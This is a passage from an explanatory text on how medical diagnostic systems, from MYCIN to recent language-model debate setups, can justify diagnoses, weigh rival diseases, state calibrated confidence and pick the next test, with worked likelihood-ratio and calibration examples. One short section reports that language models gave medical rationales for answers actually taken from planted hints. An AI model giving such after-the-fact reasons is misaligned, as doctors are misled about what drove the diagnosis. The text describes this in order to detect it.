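In 1993, Clancey still thought his division into strategy, structure and support was sound, but he had changed his mind about support. He had originally seen it as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now thought that people could find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances changed, and that a useful record would explain what had been wrong with the previous version of the rule, given how people had used it.

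A designer should also store the reasons for changes to the system's rules. Suppose a hospital raises the threshold for a blood test because the old one produced too many false alarms in pregnant women. A doctor would learn more about when to trust the new threshold from a note of that change than from a paragraph of physiology. The physiology is still needed, because the hospital also needs a reason to expect the test to work at all.

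### Mechanisms and citations from language models

All these systems took a lot of work to build because people had to supply the reasons in advance. A language model can generate a mechanism for almost any link between a finding and a disease, with references, even if no one has stored them beforehand. The doctor then has to check whether each reference exists and supports the claim.

Software can check that a reference exists by looking it up in a database, but checking that the reference supports the claim requires reading the source. The system should therefore display the passage it relies on along with the title.

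A real reference can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions and compared about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of responses were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search did better, but its sources still failed to support about 30 percent of its individual statements.

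The hospital also has to decide whether to count responses or individual claims. Counting claims is better because, if one unsupported sentence fails a whole response, long responses will tend to look worse than short ones.

### Why a correct mechanism is not enough

Even a true mechanism with a sound reference doesn't show that the system relied on that mechanism to reach its diagnosis. In the experiments with planted hints, language models gave medical reasons for answers that had come from the hints. A mechanism is especially easy to add afterwards because it is the same for every patient. A model that took its meningitis diagnosis from a referral letter could describe the physiology of spinal fluid just as accurately as one that had used the glucose reading.

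The tests in the previous section can show whether the glucose reading affected the diagnosis. It is harder to test whether the mechanism affected it, but one of MYCIN's rules suggests a method. A rash of tiny red spots normally counts as evidence that the bacterium Neisseria is causing a patient's meningitis. The rule doesn't apply if the patient has leukemia, which could itself cause the rash. A tester can therefore add leukemia to the case and see whether the system gives the rash less weight. If it doesn't, the system was not using the causal reasoning it gave in its answer. If it does, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the system may have learned the exception without learning the reason for it.

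### When to accept an answer

An answer to the warrant question is acceptable if it names a source or mechanism the doctor can check, and says so when the link is only statistical. The table applies this standard to four invented explanations of why low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis.

| Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Low glucose is typical of bacterial meningitis." | Reject. This restates the link and gives the doctor nothing to check. |
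| "The bacteria eat the glucose." | Check, then reject. The answer names a mechanism, but a search will show that research has discredited it. |
| "In this study of 600 patients, low glucose was far more common in bacterial than in viral meningitis. The study doesn't show why." | Accept if the study exists and contains the result. |
| "My training data contain this pattern." | Reject. The answer admits that the link is statistical but identifies no cases that anyone could examine. |

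The rule doesn't require a mechanism, so a neural network that classifies X-rays can satisfy it. Its developers can identify the past cases in which a pattern accompanied a disease, and state that they know of no other reason why the pattern supports the diagnosis. A doctor can then consider whether those patients resembled the current one. For any inference from effect to cause, the system should also list the main alternative causes, as Wallis and Shortliffe's program did.

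### Can doctors do any better?

A critic could say that this holds programs to a higher standard than people. Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. When they did offer reasons, they spoke so slowly and tentatively that they clearly had not consciously used those reasons in reaching their conclusions. He didn't regard this as a failing, because the steps between a finding and a conclusion are usually the same from one patient to the next, so an expert has no need to repeat them.

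The objection would defeat a rule that always required a mechanism, but it is weaker against this rule, which also accepts a source. A doctor who has forgotten the mechanism can still say "I don't know why, but it's in the guideline" and show a colleague the page, and a program has to do no more than that. This may even be easier for a program, which can store a source for every link, whereas a doctor has to remember where to look.

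There is also reason to be stricter with programs, because they can't always detect when a rule has stopped applying. Clancey describes an outbreak of a fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it did not normally occur. Patients usually caught it by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds had carried the organism to the coast. MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed these cases, but a human expert could, because the mechanism of the disease had not changed, only its route to the patient. A doctor who can't recite the reason for a rule may still be able to work it out when an unusual case requires it. When a program uses the rule, the doctor may have to judge whether it still applies, and needs the reason to do so.

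## Answering why another disease was rejected

A finding that supports a diagnosis for a sound medical reason can support another disease just as well. The woman with suspected anemia had a fever, a cough and dark urine, and leukemia would account for all three. To defend its diagnosis, the system has to answer the rivals question by explaining why it chose this disease rather than another. A doctor checks for a different fault with the contrary-findings question, by asking whether the system considered a particular finding and what the diagnosis leaves unexplained.

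### MYCIN's replies about streptococcus and oxygen

Scott and colleagues print MYCIN's reply to a physician who asked why it had ruled out streptococcus for ORGANISM-1. To answer such a question, the program looked up every rule that could have led to the rejected conclusion, then used the history tree to find out why each one had failed. Only RULE033 could have identified the organism as a streptococcus. The program offered to explain why that rule had failed, and when the physician typed 33, it replied that it had never tried the rule because it had already found the second condition, a round shape, to be false. When asked about the shape, it answered that the organism was definitely a rod.

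This reply is adequate because streptococci are round, so a single fact excludes them. MYCIN did less well with rivals that were still possible. Its final list for ORGANISM-1 put E. coli first with a certainty factor of .74 and Bacteroides close behind at .7. A physician would have had more reason to ask about Bacteroides than about streptococcus. When someone asked whether MYCIN had considered Bacteroides, the program replied that RULE095 had supported it with a certainty of .7, but the reply did not mention E. coli.

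MYCIN had some of the information needed to compare E. coli with Bacteroides. In another example, the physician asks how it used the organism's aerobicity, meaning how it grows with or without oxygen. MYCIN listed three rules that had used this fact, five that had failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but had not succeeded. Two of the first three, RULE003 and RULE084, had supported E. coli. MYCIN had also concluded that ORGANISM-1 could grow with or without oxygen, while its stored entry for Bacteroides described it as anaerobic. The organism's aerobicity was therefore a reason to prefer E. coli to Bacteroides. A microbiologist would probably mention this first, but a physician using MYCIN had to ask three questions and match up the rule numbers to find it.

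The aerobicity reply thoroughly answers "did you take this finding into account?" It separates the rules that the fact blocked from those that failed anyway. But a list of 17 rule numbers doesn't show which organism the fact favoured, or how strongly.

### Which reasons are worth giving

Gilbert describes two obstacles to answering negative questions. The first is that the usual trace includes only the rules that succeeded, which MYCIN's designers avoided by recording failures as well. The second, which is harder to remove, is that while a conclusion usually has one explanation, the chain of steps that led to it, there are indefinitely many reasons why a system did not reach some other conclusion. Gilbert thinks the user would find all but a few of these reasons irrelevant or contrived, even if the system's knowledge were complete.

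In the anemia case, the system rejected leukemia because the blood contained no blasts. It might also have diagnosed leukemia if someone had written a rule that dark urine proves leukemia, or if the laboratory had swapped the woman's sample with a leukemia patient's. An explanation could cite any of these reasons, but only the absence of blasts would help the doctor. The system needs a standard of relevance to select that reason.

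Much of that standard comes from the doctor's question. Gilbert argues that people mostly want an explanation when they cannot account for a result themselves, or can do so only with ideas that conflict with their own beliefs. A doctor who brings up leukemia presumably thinks it fits the case, so the relevant reasons are the findings that fit one disease better than the other. The system can leave out findings that fit both diseases equally well, but it must include any that favour leukemia, because the doctor may be relying on them. Designers recognised the need for comparisons early on. Users of BLAH, the 1980 system that shortened its traces, could ask why it preferred one recommendation to another.

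### Weighing anemia against leukemia

The likelihood ratio measures how well a finding separates two diseases. It is the probability of the finding in patients with one disease divided by its probability in patients with the other:

LR = P(finding | anemia) / P(finding | leukemia)

A ratio above 1 favours anemia and a ratio below 1 favours leukemia. If the ratio is exactly 1, the finding is no help in choosing between them. Bayes' theorem then has a simple form:

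odds after the findings = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ × …

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of a likelihood ratio is the finding's weight of evidence. The philosopher Charles Peirce used this phrase because these quantities add up like weights on a scale. In base 2, a weight of +1 doubles the odds and a weight of −1 halves them.

The table applies this to the woman's blood results, using numbers that are all invented for illustration. The starting assumption is that leukemia is four times as common as this kind of anemia among women who arrive with her symptoms.

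| Evidence | Probability with anemia | Probability with leukemia | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Running total | Odds of anemia to leukemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blood results | – | – | – | −2 | −2 | 1 to 4 |
| Spherical red cells | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | +2 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Panagglutinin | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | +4 | 4 | 16 to 1 |
| No blasts | 0.96 | 0.12 | 8 | +3 | 7 | 128 to 1 |
| High white cell count | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1/2 | −1 | 6 | 64 to 1 |

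The system can read its answer from the table. Leukemia was more likely at first. The panagglutinin and the absence of blasts did the most to reverse this, and the spherical cells helped. The high white cell count favours leukemia, but only by a factor of two. In the conversation that Bodlović and colleagues wrote, the system never volunteered a finding that counted against its diagnosis. With the table, the doctor sees such a finding without asking and can dispute any row.

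The final odds compare only these two diseases. They give a 98.5 percent probability of autoimmune anemia if the woman must have one or the other, and a lower one if she might have something else. The weights also apply only to this pair. Hereditary spherocytosis makes red cells spherical too, so the spherical cells would do little to separate it from autoimmune anemia. A system therefore cannot use one fixed list of "evidence for anemia" to explain why it rejected each rival, and has to recalculate the weights for whichever rival the doctor names.

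### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding the weights is correct only if the findings are conditionally independent. This means that among patients with the same disease, having one finding does not make another more or less likely:

P(finding₁ and finding₂ | disease) = P(finding₁ | disease) × P(finding₂ | disease)

Two rows of the table probably break this rule, because the antibody leads to the damage that makes the red cells spherical. Suppose 70 percent of patients with the antibody have spherical cells, whichever of the two diseases they have. Once the laboratory has found the antibody, the spherical cells no longer help distinguish the diseases. Their likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.70, or 1, and their weight is zero. The total falls from 6 to 4, and the odds fall from 64:1 to 16:1. The chance of leukemia rises from 1 in 65 to 1 in 17, which might well change what the doctor does next.

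After this correction, the weight of each finding depends on the order in which the system processes them. If the spherical cells come first, they keep their weight of +2 and the antibody adds only +2. Their combined weight is +4 in either order, so the clearest display would put both in a single row.

A cruder kind of double counting occurs when two documents report the same fact. If a referral letter repeats the laboratory's panagglutinin result and the program counts it as a new finding, the original total rises from 6 to 10, and the odds rise to over 1,000 to 1 without any new evidence. A program can catch this if it records where each finding came from.

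A long list of supporting findings may look like a stronger defence than it is if the program treats related findings as independent. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes from tissue under a microscope. In some of these diseases, finding abundant follicles (round clusters of immune cells) greatly increases the chance that the nearby sinuses, the channels between them, are partly or completely destroyed. The first probabilistic version of Pathfinder treated such features as independent to keep the work manageable, and a later version included the links between them. The paper also cites researchers who found that a program's accuracy fell significantly as they added features, and who traced the fall to the assumption of independence.

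Allowing for the links requires more probabilities. The later version of Pathfinder contained over 14,000, and most of the probabilities in such a system can usually come only from experts' judgement. A doctor who doubts a row of the table may therefore be doubting one specialist's estimate, and should be able to find out whose it was.

### Tables and bars that show both sides

The Glasgow Dyspepsia system, GLADYS, which Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones described in 1984, was an early system that displayed opposing evidence. Dyspepsia is pain or discomfort in the upper abdomen. According to *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference*, GLADYS explained a conclusion with a table of the factors that contributed to it and those that conflicted with it. *Taking a calculated risk*, by Spiegelhalter, Crean and colleagues, used 14 simple questions to calculate the chance that a patient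 had an ulcer. *Making better decisions*, a 1990 article in the *British Medical Journal*, refers to the method in its subtitle as "the Spiegelhalter-Knill-Jones approach".

A table of this kind shows doctors the contrary evidence even if they did not think to ask for it. But an index for the presence of an ulcer compares having an ulcer with not having one. It may not explain why the patient has an ulcer rather than gallstones, because a symptom can be good evidence of an ulcer in general and still be just as common in patients with gallstones.

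Pathfinder compared two named diseases. In the published consultation, a pathologist reports that follicles fill more than 90 percent of the tissue section, lie back to back and show prominent polarity. The two leading diagnoses are the early phase of AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth of the follicles. Pathfinder recommends looking for monocytoid cells, a type of immune cell, and draws a bar for each possible result. If the cells are absent, the result slightly favours hyperplasia. If they are present or prominent, it strongly favours AIDS, and if they are confluent, it favours neither. The pathologist reports that they are prominent, which leaves early AIDS as the only diagnosis.

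Heckerman and colleagues use these bars to justify the choice of the next observation, but a designer could easily adapt them to defend a diagnosis. The program would draw one bar for the actual result of each test the pathologist had already done, and the bar's direction would show which disease the result favoured. The doctor would then see the weight column of the anemia table as a chart.

### Findings that the diagnosis leaves unexplained

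A comparison of two diseases can hide a finding that neither of them explains. Suppose the woman also had a rash that occurs in 1 percent of patients with the anemia and 1 percent of those with leukemia. Its likelihood ratio is 1 and its weight is zero, so a system that showed only evidence favoring one of the two diseases would omit the rash, even though it could be the best clue that she has a third disease.

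To answer the second half of the contrary-findings question, the system has to check each finding against the chosen diagnosis alone. It should test whether the disease makes the finding more common than it is in similar patients without the disease. This is better than checking whether the finding has a low probability, because a white cell count of exactly 16,900 is improbable in any disease. Autoimmune anemia would probably fail this test for the cough. The infection explains the cough, which is a good reason for the system to have diagnosed anemia associated with a respiratory infection.

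Most patients have some minor complaint unrelated to their illness, so the unexplained findings should be listed in order of importance. According to Heckerman and colleagues, the designers of Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a program covering more than 600 diseases and about 4,000 findings, gave each finding an "import", which was lower if a trivial illness such as a cold was likely to cause the finding. Import was one part of a scoring scheme that Heckerman and colleagues call ad hoc. A system that calculates with probabilities could still use import to sort the unexplained findings, putting a runny nose at the bottom of the list, without adding import to the weights.

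In *ASCODI*, Battefeld, Liedeker and colleagues propose a system for neurologists whose patients have briefly lost consciousness. They want doctors to be able to ask which symptoms the current hypotheses cannot explain, and why the system rates a hypothesis as less likely than the doctor does. The system should also warn a doctor who submits a diagnosis without having considered a viable alternative. In their example, a doctor has settled on an epileptic seizure, and the system warns that the seizure could be psychogenic and recommends exploring the patient's psychological history. The doctor can overrule the warning, since the doctor is responsible for the outcome. When they described the system in 2024, it was unfinished, and they had not tested whether it improves anyone's reasoning.

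### Language models that argue over a diagnosis

A language model can easily produce a ranked list of diseases with a reason for each, but the list may not compare them, because each reason can concern only one disease. Weighing one disease against another was also the weakest skill of all 32 models in the 2026 test of clinical reasoning. Several research groups have therefore tried making models argue with each other.

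*Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes DxChain, a system that ends with a debate. A judge model first labels each proposed diagnosis as confident, ambiguous or incorrect. For each ambiguous diagnosis, an "Angel" model collects the findings in favour, while a "Devil" model looks for negative evidence, faulty logic and overlooked alternatives. The judge then keeps, modifies or discards the diagnosis.

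They tested what each phase contributed by adding the phases one at a time, using the small model GPT-4.1-Mini on 1,000 heart cases from hospital records. Planning the investigation step by step raised accuracy on the main diagnosis from 75.4 to 86.7 percent. Adding the debate left it at 86.3 percent, a difference of four cases. The debate did improve the full list of diagnoses, which matters because these patients had 14 recorded diagnoses on average. The list's F1 score against the hospital's, which penalises both missing and surplus diagnoses, rose from 44.5 to 47.5 on one measure of similarity and from 53.6 to 55.0 on another.

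The debate produced somewhat better lists of secondary diagnoses, which Lv and colleagues take as a gain in logical consistency. However, both scores compare the names of diseases, and nobody graded the arguments. A doctor might find the Angel's and Devil's arguments useful, but showing this would take a separate test.

You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, give the debaters something to measure. Several copies of a language model play medical specialists. Each specialist edits the case, for example by negating or replacing a finding that supports its diagnosis, and measures how far the model's probability for that diagnosis falls. You and colleagues call this fall the Counterfactual Probability Gap:

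gap = P(diagnosis | original case) − P(diagnosis | edited case)

The specialists discuss the gaps over several rounds, and a judge model makes the final choice. In one case, a patient had fluid in the lungs after surgery for bleeding in the brain. The model playing the lung specialist first diagnosed acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe failure of the lungs themselves. The models playing a neurosurgeon and an independent clinician emphasised the brain bleed and the timing of the symptoms. The lung specialist then changed to the correct diagnosis, neurogenic pulmonary edema, in which a brain injury causes the fluid.

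This is close to the removal test for the grounds question, and the gap alone answers only that question. Suppose removing a fever lowers the probability of pneumonia from 60 to 40 percent and that of influenza from 30 to 20 percent. The gap for pneumonia is 20 points, yet pneumonia is twice as likely as influenza both before and after. The fever is evidence for both diseases and does not help choose between them. For the rivals question, the system should report how the edit changes the ratio of the two diseases' probabilities.

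You et al. tested the method with seven models on three sets of 80 to 100 cases, and it had the highest average accuracy with every model. They report a gain over ordinary step-by-step prompting of 13.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B but only 2.2 percent for m1, a small medical model. In a 30-case trial, removing the editing step cut the number of cases Llama got right from 13 to seven (43.3 to 23.3 percent). With so few cases, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

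Two physicians also judged the quality of the defence by comparing 12 pairs of written reasoning, each with one from the new method and one from ordinary prompting. Both methods had reached the right diagnosis in half the pairs and a wrong one in the other half, so the physicians could not favour whichever method was more often correct. They trusted the new method's reasoning more in 66.7 percent of the comparisons and the ordinary reasoning more in 16.7 percent. They also noted that the new method gave more detail on why it had ruled out other diseases. This is direct evidence of a better defence, but it comes from only 12 pairs and two physicians who were co-authors of the paper. The new method's reasoning was also unreliable, with a factual error recorded in 37.5 percent of the ratings.

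If copies of one model take both sides of a debate, they are likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge, and neither will argue for a disease that the model never considers. More rounds may not fix this. The doctor also can't assume that the judge's decision depended on the debate. A tester could check by deleting the Devil's best argument from the transcript and running the judge again.

### Signs of a bad answer

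A doctor can spot several faults without access to the system's records. The invented examples below are all replies to the question "Why not leukemia?"

- **The system defeats a rival that nobody proposed.** "Anemia explains the blood results far better than influenza does." This may be true, but the doctor didn't mention influenza. Beating a weak rival is easy and does nothing to exclude leukemia.
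- **The same finding counts for both diseases.** "Her fever supports the diagnosis", from a system that also lists fever as a sign of leukemia. The system should say which disease makes the fever more likely, or leave it out of the comparison.
- **The answer only repeats the ranking.** "Leukemia had a lower score." The doctor needs to know which findings lowered it.
- **Nothing counts against the winner.** Real cases rarely point entirely one way. If the reply omits the high white cell count, the doctor should ask about it directly.
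- **The answer is silent about what remains unexplained.** "Anemia is the best explanation" could be true of a diagnosis that leaves the cough and a rash unaccounted for. If the system found nothing unexplained, it should say so, because the doctor can't otherwise tell whether it looked.

A system may also claim to have rejected a disease that it never examined, which is a harder fault to detect. MYCIN avoided this. When a physician asked why it had not needed to know whether ORGANISM-1 was a contaminant, it replied that it had never had reason to find out and listed six rules that would have required the answer, so the physician knew that contamination was still possible. Contamination is a serious rival explanation because if the bacteria entered the sample from outside, the blood culture is not evidence of an infection.

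## Answering how sure the system is and what would change its mind

A doctor who understands why the system ranked one disease above another still has to decide how far to rely on the result. Three questions help with that decision: how sure the system is (confidence), which further finding would change the diagnosis (change), and whether the system can judge this kind of case (scope). MYCIN attached a number to each conclusion, but its builders found it much harder to say what the number meant.

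### How MYCIN reached .74 for E. coli

When two pieces of evidence support the same conclusion with certainty factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combines them as follows:

combined factor = a + b(1 − a)

If the first piece of evidence has a factor of *a* and the second has a factor of *b*, the second closes a fraction *b* of the gap between *a* and 1. For example, factors of .5 and .9 give .5 + .9 × .5 = .95.

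MYCIN's reply about E. coli gave the running total after each of three rules, but not how much each rule had added. A reader can recover this by turning the formula round, so that *b* = (new total − old total) / (1 − old total). The printout in Scott and colleagues also shows that the physician had suggested E. coli at question 9, before the rules reached their conclusions after questions 20, 22 and 24. If the physician's figure went into the total first, the contributions were:

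| Source | Total before | Total after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's suggestion | 0 | .30 | .30 |
| RULE021 | .30 | .47 | .24 |
| RULE084 | .47 | .55 | .15 |
| RULE003 | .55 | .74 | .42 |

Without the physician's suggestion, the same three contributions would have given E. coli only .63, and Bacteroides, at .7, would have come first. The physician's guess seems to have decided which organism headed the list, and MYCIN's reply did not mention this.

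RULE003 also added only .42, much less than its stated strength of .9. MYCIN multiplies a rule's strength by the certainty of its weakest condition, which suggests that one condition had a certainty of about .47. That condition would be a good starting point for a physician who wanted to dispute the result.

### Why .74 does not mean 74 percent

MYCIN's full list for the identity of ORGANISM-1 had eight entries, from E. coli at .74 down to salmonella at .02. Their values add up to about 2.5. An organism has only one identity, so if these values were probabilities, they could not total more than 1.

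Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains that a certainty factor represents a change in belief, whereas a probability says how strong the belief is after the change. He shows that MYCIN's combining rule follows from Bayes' theorem if a positive factor is read as

certainty factor = (λ − 1) / λ

where λ is a likelihood ratio, here comparing patients who have the disease with those who don't. A factor of .74 then means that the evidence multiplies the odds by about 3.8. If E. coli had a 5 percent chance beforehand, it now has about 17 percent. If it had 50 percent, it now has 79 percent.

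MYCIN's builders had defined the factor differently. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they note that under their definition, the factor is close to the hypothesis's probability if the hypothesis was initially unlikely. A factor of .74 would then raise an organism's probability from 5 percent to roughly 75 percent. A physician who asked what .74 meant could therefore have received two defensible answers, one more than four times the other.

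Heckerman's interpretation, in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), makes the arithmetic consistent only if the pieces of evidence are independent both among patients who have the disease and among those who don't. Heckerman emphasises that the model's assumptions are rarely true in practice. When findings tend to occur together, the formula double-counts them, as does adding up weights of evidence.

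The totals also rise quickly. Ten rules with a factor of only .3 each produce .97. Under MYCIN's original method, several supporting rules could bring a conclusion to .999, but a single opposing rule of .8 would then cut it to .199, just under the threshold below which the program ignored a conclusion. After Van Melle changed the formula in about 1977, the same evidence gave .99. A system should therefore record which version of its arithmetic produced each figure.

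The builders say that most of the factors mixed probability with costs and benefits. For example, the rule about Pseudomonas in burned patients carried extra weight because that organism is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. This was sensible for choosing drugs, but a physician could not tell how much of the weight reflected the likelihood of the organism and how much reflected the danger of missing it.

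MYCIN's builders kept certainty factors because the program's decisions were good. The program had to choose drugs to cover a group of likely organisms, and its builders acknowledged that there would be reason to doubt whether the highest factor identified the single best diagnosis. This is a serious weakness for a system that has to defend one diagnosis.

### Checking a stated confidence against past cases

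A probability has a meaning that anyone can test. A system is calibrated if, among all the diagnoses to which it gives a probability of *p*, a proportion *p* turn out to be correct:

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

To check this, the hospital collects past diagnoses with confirmed outcomes, sorts them into bands by stated confidence, and compares each band's average confidence with its accuracy. The table shows this comparison for 200 invented cases.

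| Stated confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 40 | 55% | 24 | 60% | 5 points |
| 60–79% | 60 | 70% | 39 | 65% | 5 points |
| 80–89% | 50 | 85% | 36 | 72% | 13 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 38 | 76% | 19 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average of the gaps weighted by the number of cases in each band, is 10.5 points here. The last row is more useful to a doctor, because it shows that when this system reports 95 percent confidence, it is right about three times in four. When asked how sure it is, the system should give both numbers.

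Accuracy estimates are less reliable in bands with few cases. With 50 cases, the standard error of a 76 percent accuracy is about six points, so the 19-point gap is almost certainly real. The five-point gap in the first row could easily be due to chance.

Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence figure informative. This system was right in 137 of the 200 cases. If it had reported 68.5 percent confidence for every patient, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall, but the doctor couldn't have used that figure to decide which diagnoses to doubt.

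### The confidence of medical language models

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five language models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and required a confidence figure with each answer. The last column counts wrong answers given with high confidence, using their threshold of 80 percent.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Wrong with high confidence |
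|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o differed by only four points in accuracy, but GPT-4o gave confident wrong answers about five times as often. None of these models is current, so the percentages are weak evidence about a system on sale today. But they show that a hospital can't infer a system's calibration from its accuracy.

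They then added warnings that the clinical information might be incomplete. Confidence hardly changed, which they interpret as a failure to recognise uncertainty. However, the questions still contained the same information, and accuracy hardly changed either, so a model that ignored these baseless warnings was arguably behaving correctly.

A system whose confidence is well calibrated on average can also be overconfident in some kinds of case. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was slightly underconfident overall, with 100 percent accuracy and average confidence of 75 to 85 percent in most conditions. But in one condition, where signs of Alzheimer-type disease competed with signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, with average confidence of 73 percent. Nine trials is a very small sample, but doctors are most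 likely to ask how sure the system is when two diagnoses are plausible, so hospitals should check calibration separately for such cases.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of open models that answer questions about medical images and found overconfidence in all of them too. Larger models were no better. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a correction method that reduced expected calibration error by 40 percent on average. The simplest correction is to replace each stated figure with the measured accuracy of its band, so that 95 percent becomes 76 percent. This works only while new patients resemble those used to measure the accuracy.

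The confidence figure a language model writes can also differ from the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. In a second experiment by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, the confidence Llama-3-8B wrote averaged 97 percent, while the probability of its chosen option averaged 28 percent. A system that reports a confidence figure should specify which of the two it is.

### Asking "what if?"

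The most direct way to find out what would change a diagnosis is to alter a finding and run the diagnosis again. Chelsom (1990), in *The Interpretation of Data in Intensive Care Medicine*, built a program that did this for disorders of acidity and oxygen in the blood. It accepted questions such as "What if <finding> was <value>?" and "Suppose that <finding> was <value>". The program copied its working data to a separate area, so that the original diagnosis stayed intact, then substituted the new value and made a fresh diagnosis. Further questions applied to the hypothetical patient until the user asked to go back.

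In one printed dialogue, the patient had very acidic blood (pH 7.01) and a high carbon dioxide pressure of about 10 kilopascals. The program diagnosed a mixed acidosis, with causes in both the lungs and the metabolism. The doctor asked what would happen if the carbon dioxide pressure were 3.7 kilopascals, and the program changed its diagnosis to a partially compensated metabolic acidosis. The doctor thus learned that the lung component of the diagnosis depended on that measurement.

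A what-if answer comes from running the diagnostic procedure itself, so it is faithful to that procedure, while a written explanation may not be. In the same dialogue, the program first listed high carbon dioxide among its reasons for diagnosing the mixed acidosis. When the user asked how carbon dioxide had affected the diagnosis, it replied that this finding had ruled the mixed acidosis out. One of those explanations must be wrong, and rerunning the case is a good way to find out which.

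The imagined patient must still be possible, so the acidity, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate in the blood must satisfy the chemical equation that relates them. If carbon dioxide fell to 3.7 and this patient's bicarbonate stayed at 19.3, the pH would be about 7.46, slightly alkaline. The program still diagnosed an acidosis, so it had apparently kept the old pH. That would be reasonable if the user meant a patient with equally acidic blood and much less bicarbonate. The system should ask which measurement to hold fixed, or at least report which one it held fixed.

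Doctors may also not know which finding to ask about. MYCIN could report that it had never looked for a blood count and would have needed one only for RULE109, which concerned contamination. It could not show whether any blood count would have changed the diagnosis. A better system would try each plausible result of each missing test and list the results that would rank another disease first.

### Choosing the next finding

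Such a list may contain a dozen tests, so the system also needs a way to rank them. The usual measure is expected information gain, which is how much a test should reduce uncertainty, averaged over its possible results. With two diseases, one of which has probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when the diseases are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The expected gain from a test is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after it:

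gain = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

When the doctor knows only that the woman with suspected anemia has spherical red cells, anemia and leukemia are equally likely on the invented figures in the previous section. The doctor can look next for the antibody panagglutinin or for blasts.

| Result | Chance of this result | Chance of anemia afterwards | Uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
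| Panagglutinin present | 42.5% | 94% | 0.32 bits |
| Panagglutinin absent | 57.5% | 17% | 0.67 bits |
| No blasts | 54% | 89% | 0.50 bits |
| Blasts present | 46% | 4% | 0.26 bits |

The antibody test leaves 0.52 bits of uncertainty on average, a gain of 0.48. The search for blasts leaves 0.39, a gain of 0.61, so it is the better next step. A doctor who chose the more likely disease after the antibody test would be wrong 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent after the search for blasts.

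This reverses the order of importance in the finished diagnosis, where panagglutinin was the strongest single argument for anemia. Finding panagglutinin supports anemia more strongly than finding no blasts, but it is absent in anemia often enough that a negative result is only weak evidence against the disease. A system that recommended tests by how strongly a positive result would support its leading diagnosis would choose the wrong test.

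The value of a test also depends on what the doctor already knows. In one of Chelsom's cases, the program used the pH and carbon dioxide pressure to give metabolic alkalosis a probability of .782. Adding the measured bicarbonate and base excess did not change that probability, because the program had already calculated close approximations of both from the pH and carbon dioxide pressure.

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a language model that questions patients. The model lists candidate diseases with probabilities and writes possible questions, some meant to refute the leading disease and others to confirm less likely ones. The system estimates how the answers would shift the probabilities, asks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most, updates the list and repeats. Its measure of uncertainty gives less weight to distinctions between closely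 related diseases, so a question that could exclude a whole group of related diseases scores higher than one that separates two kinds of pneumonia.

MedClarify was tested on 469 cases, with a language model playing the patient. In one, a 50-year-old man has had severe lower chest pain for an hour. A version without the selection method kept asking mostly about the heart and lungs, and diagnosed acute coronary syndrome. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had drunk alcohol recently, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis.

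With nearly all the clinical details hidden at the start, MedClarify was about 27 percentage points more accurate than a model that answered immediately, but only 5.7 points more accurate than one that asked questions without the selection method. Most of the improvement in this test therefore came from asking questions at all, although selection also slightly reduced the number of questions, from 9.81 to 8.96 per case. Selection mattered more when only one kind of information was missing. It improved accuracy by 22.8 points on one set of cases with the imaging results hidden. With nearly all the details hidden, however, the system was right in fewer than half the cases in each of the three sets.

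### When it is reasonable to stop

Some systems stop asking questions after a fixed count. *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (Tabassum and Kaiser, 2025) describes a chatbot that asks about symptoms until the user has confirmed about eight, then requests test results for the three likeliest conditions. This rule is easy to explain, but eight symptoms shared by two diseases don't distinguish between them, whereas one decisive result could. MYCIN limited its questions more crudely, by ignoring conditions with a certainty below .2 so that the physician wasn't asked about weak leads.

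A better rule is to stop when no available result would change what the doctor does. If missing leukemia would do 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation, the doctor should investigate whenever the probability of leukemia is above 5 percent.

Applied to the woman's case, the rule works like this:

1. The search finds no blasts, which leaves leukemia at 11 percent. This is above the line, so the doctor can't dismiss it yet.
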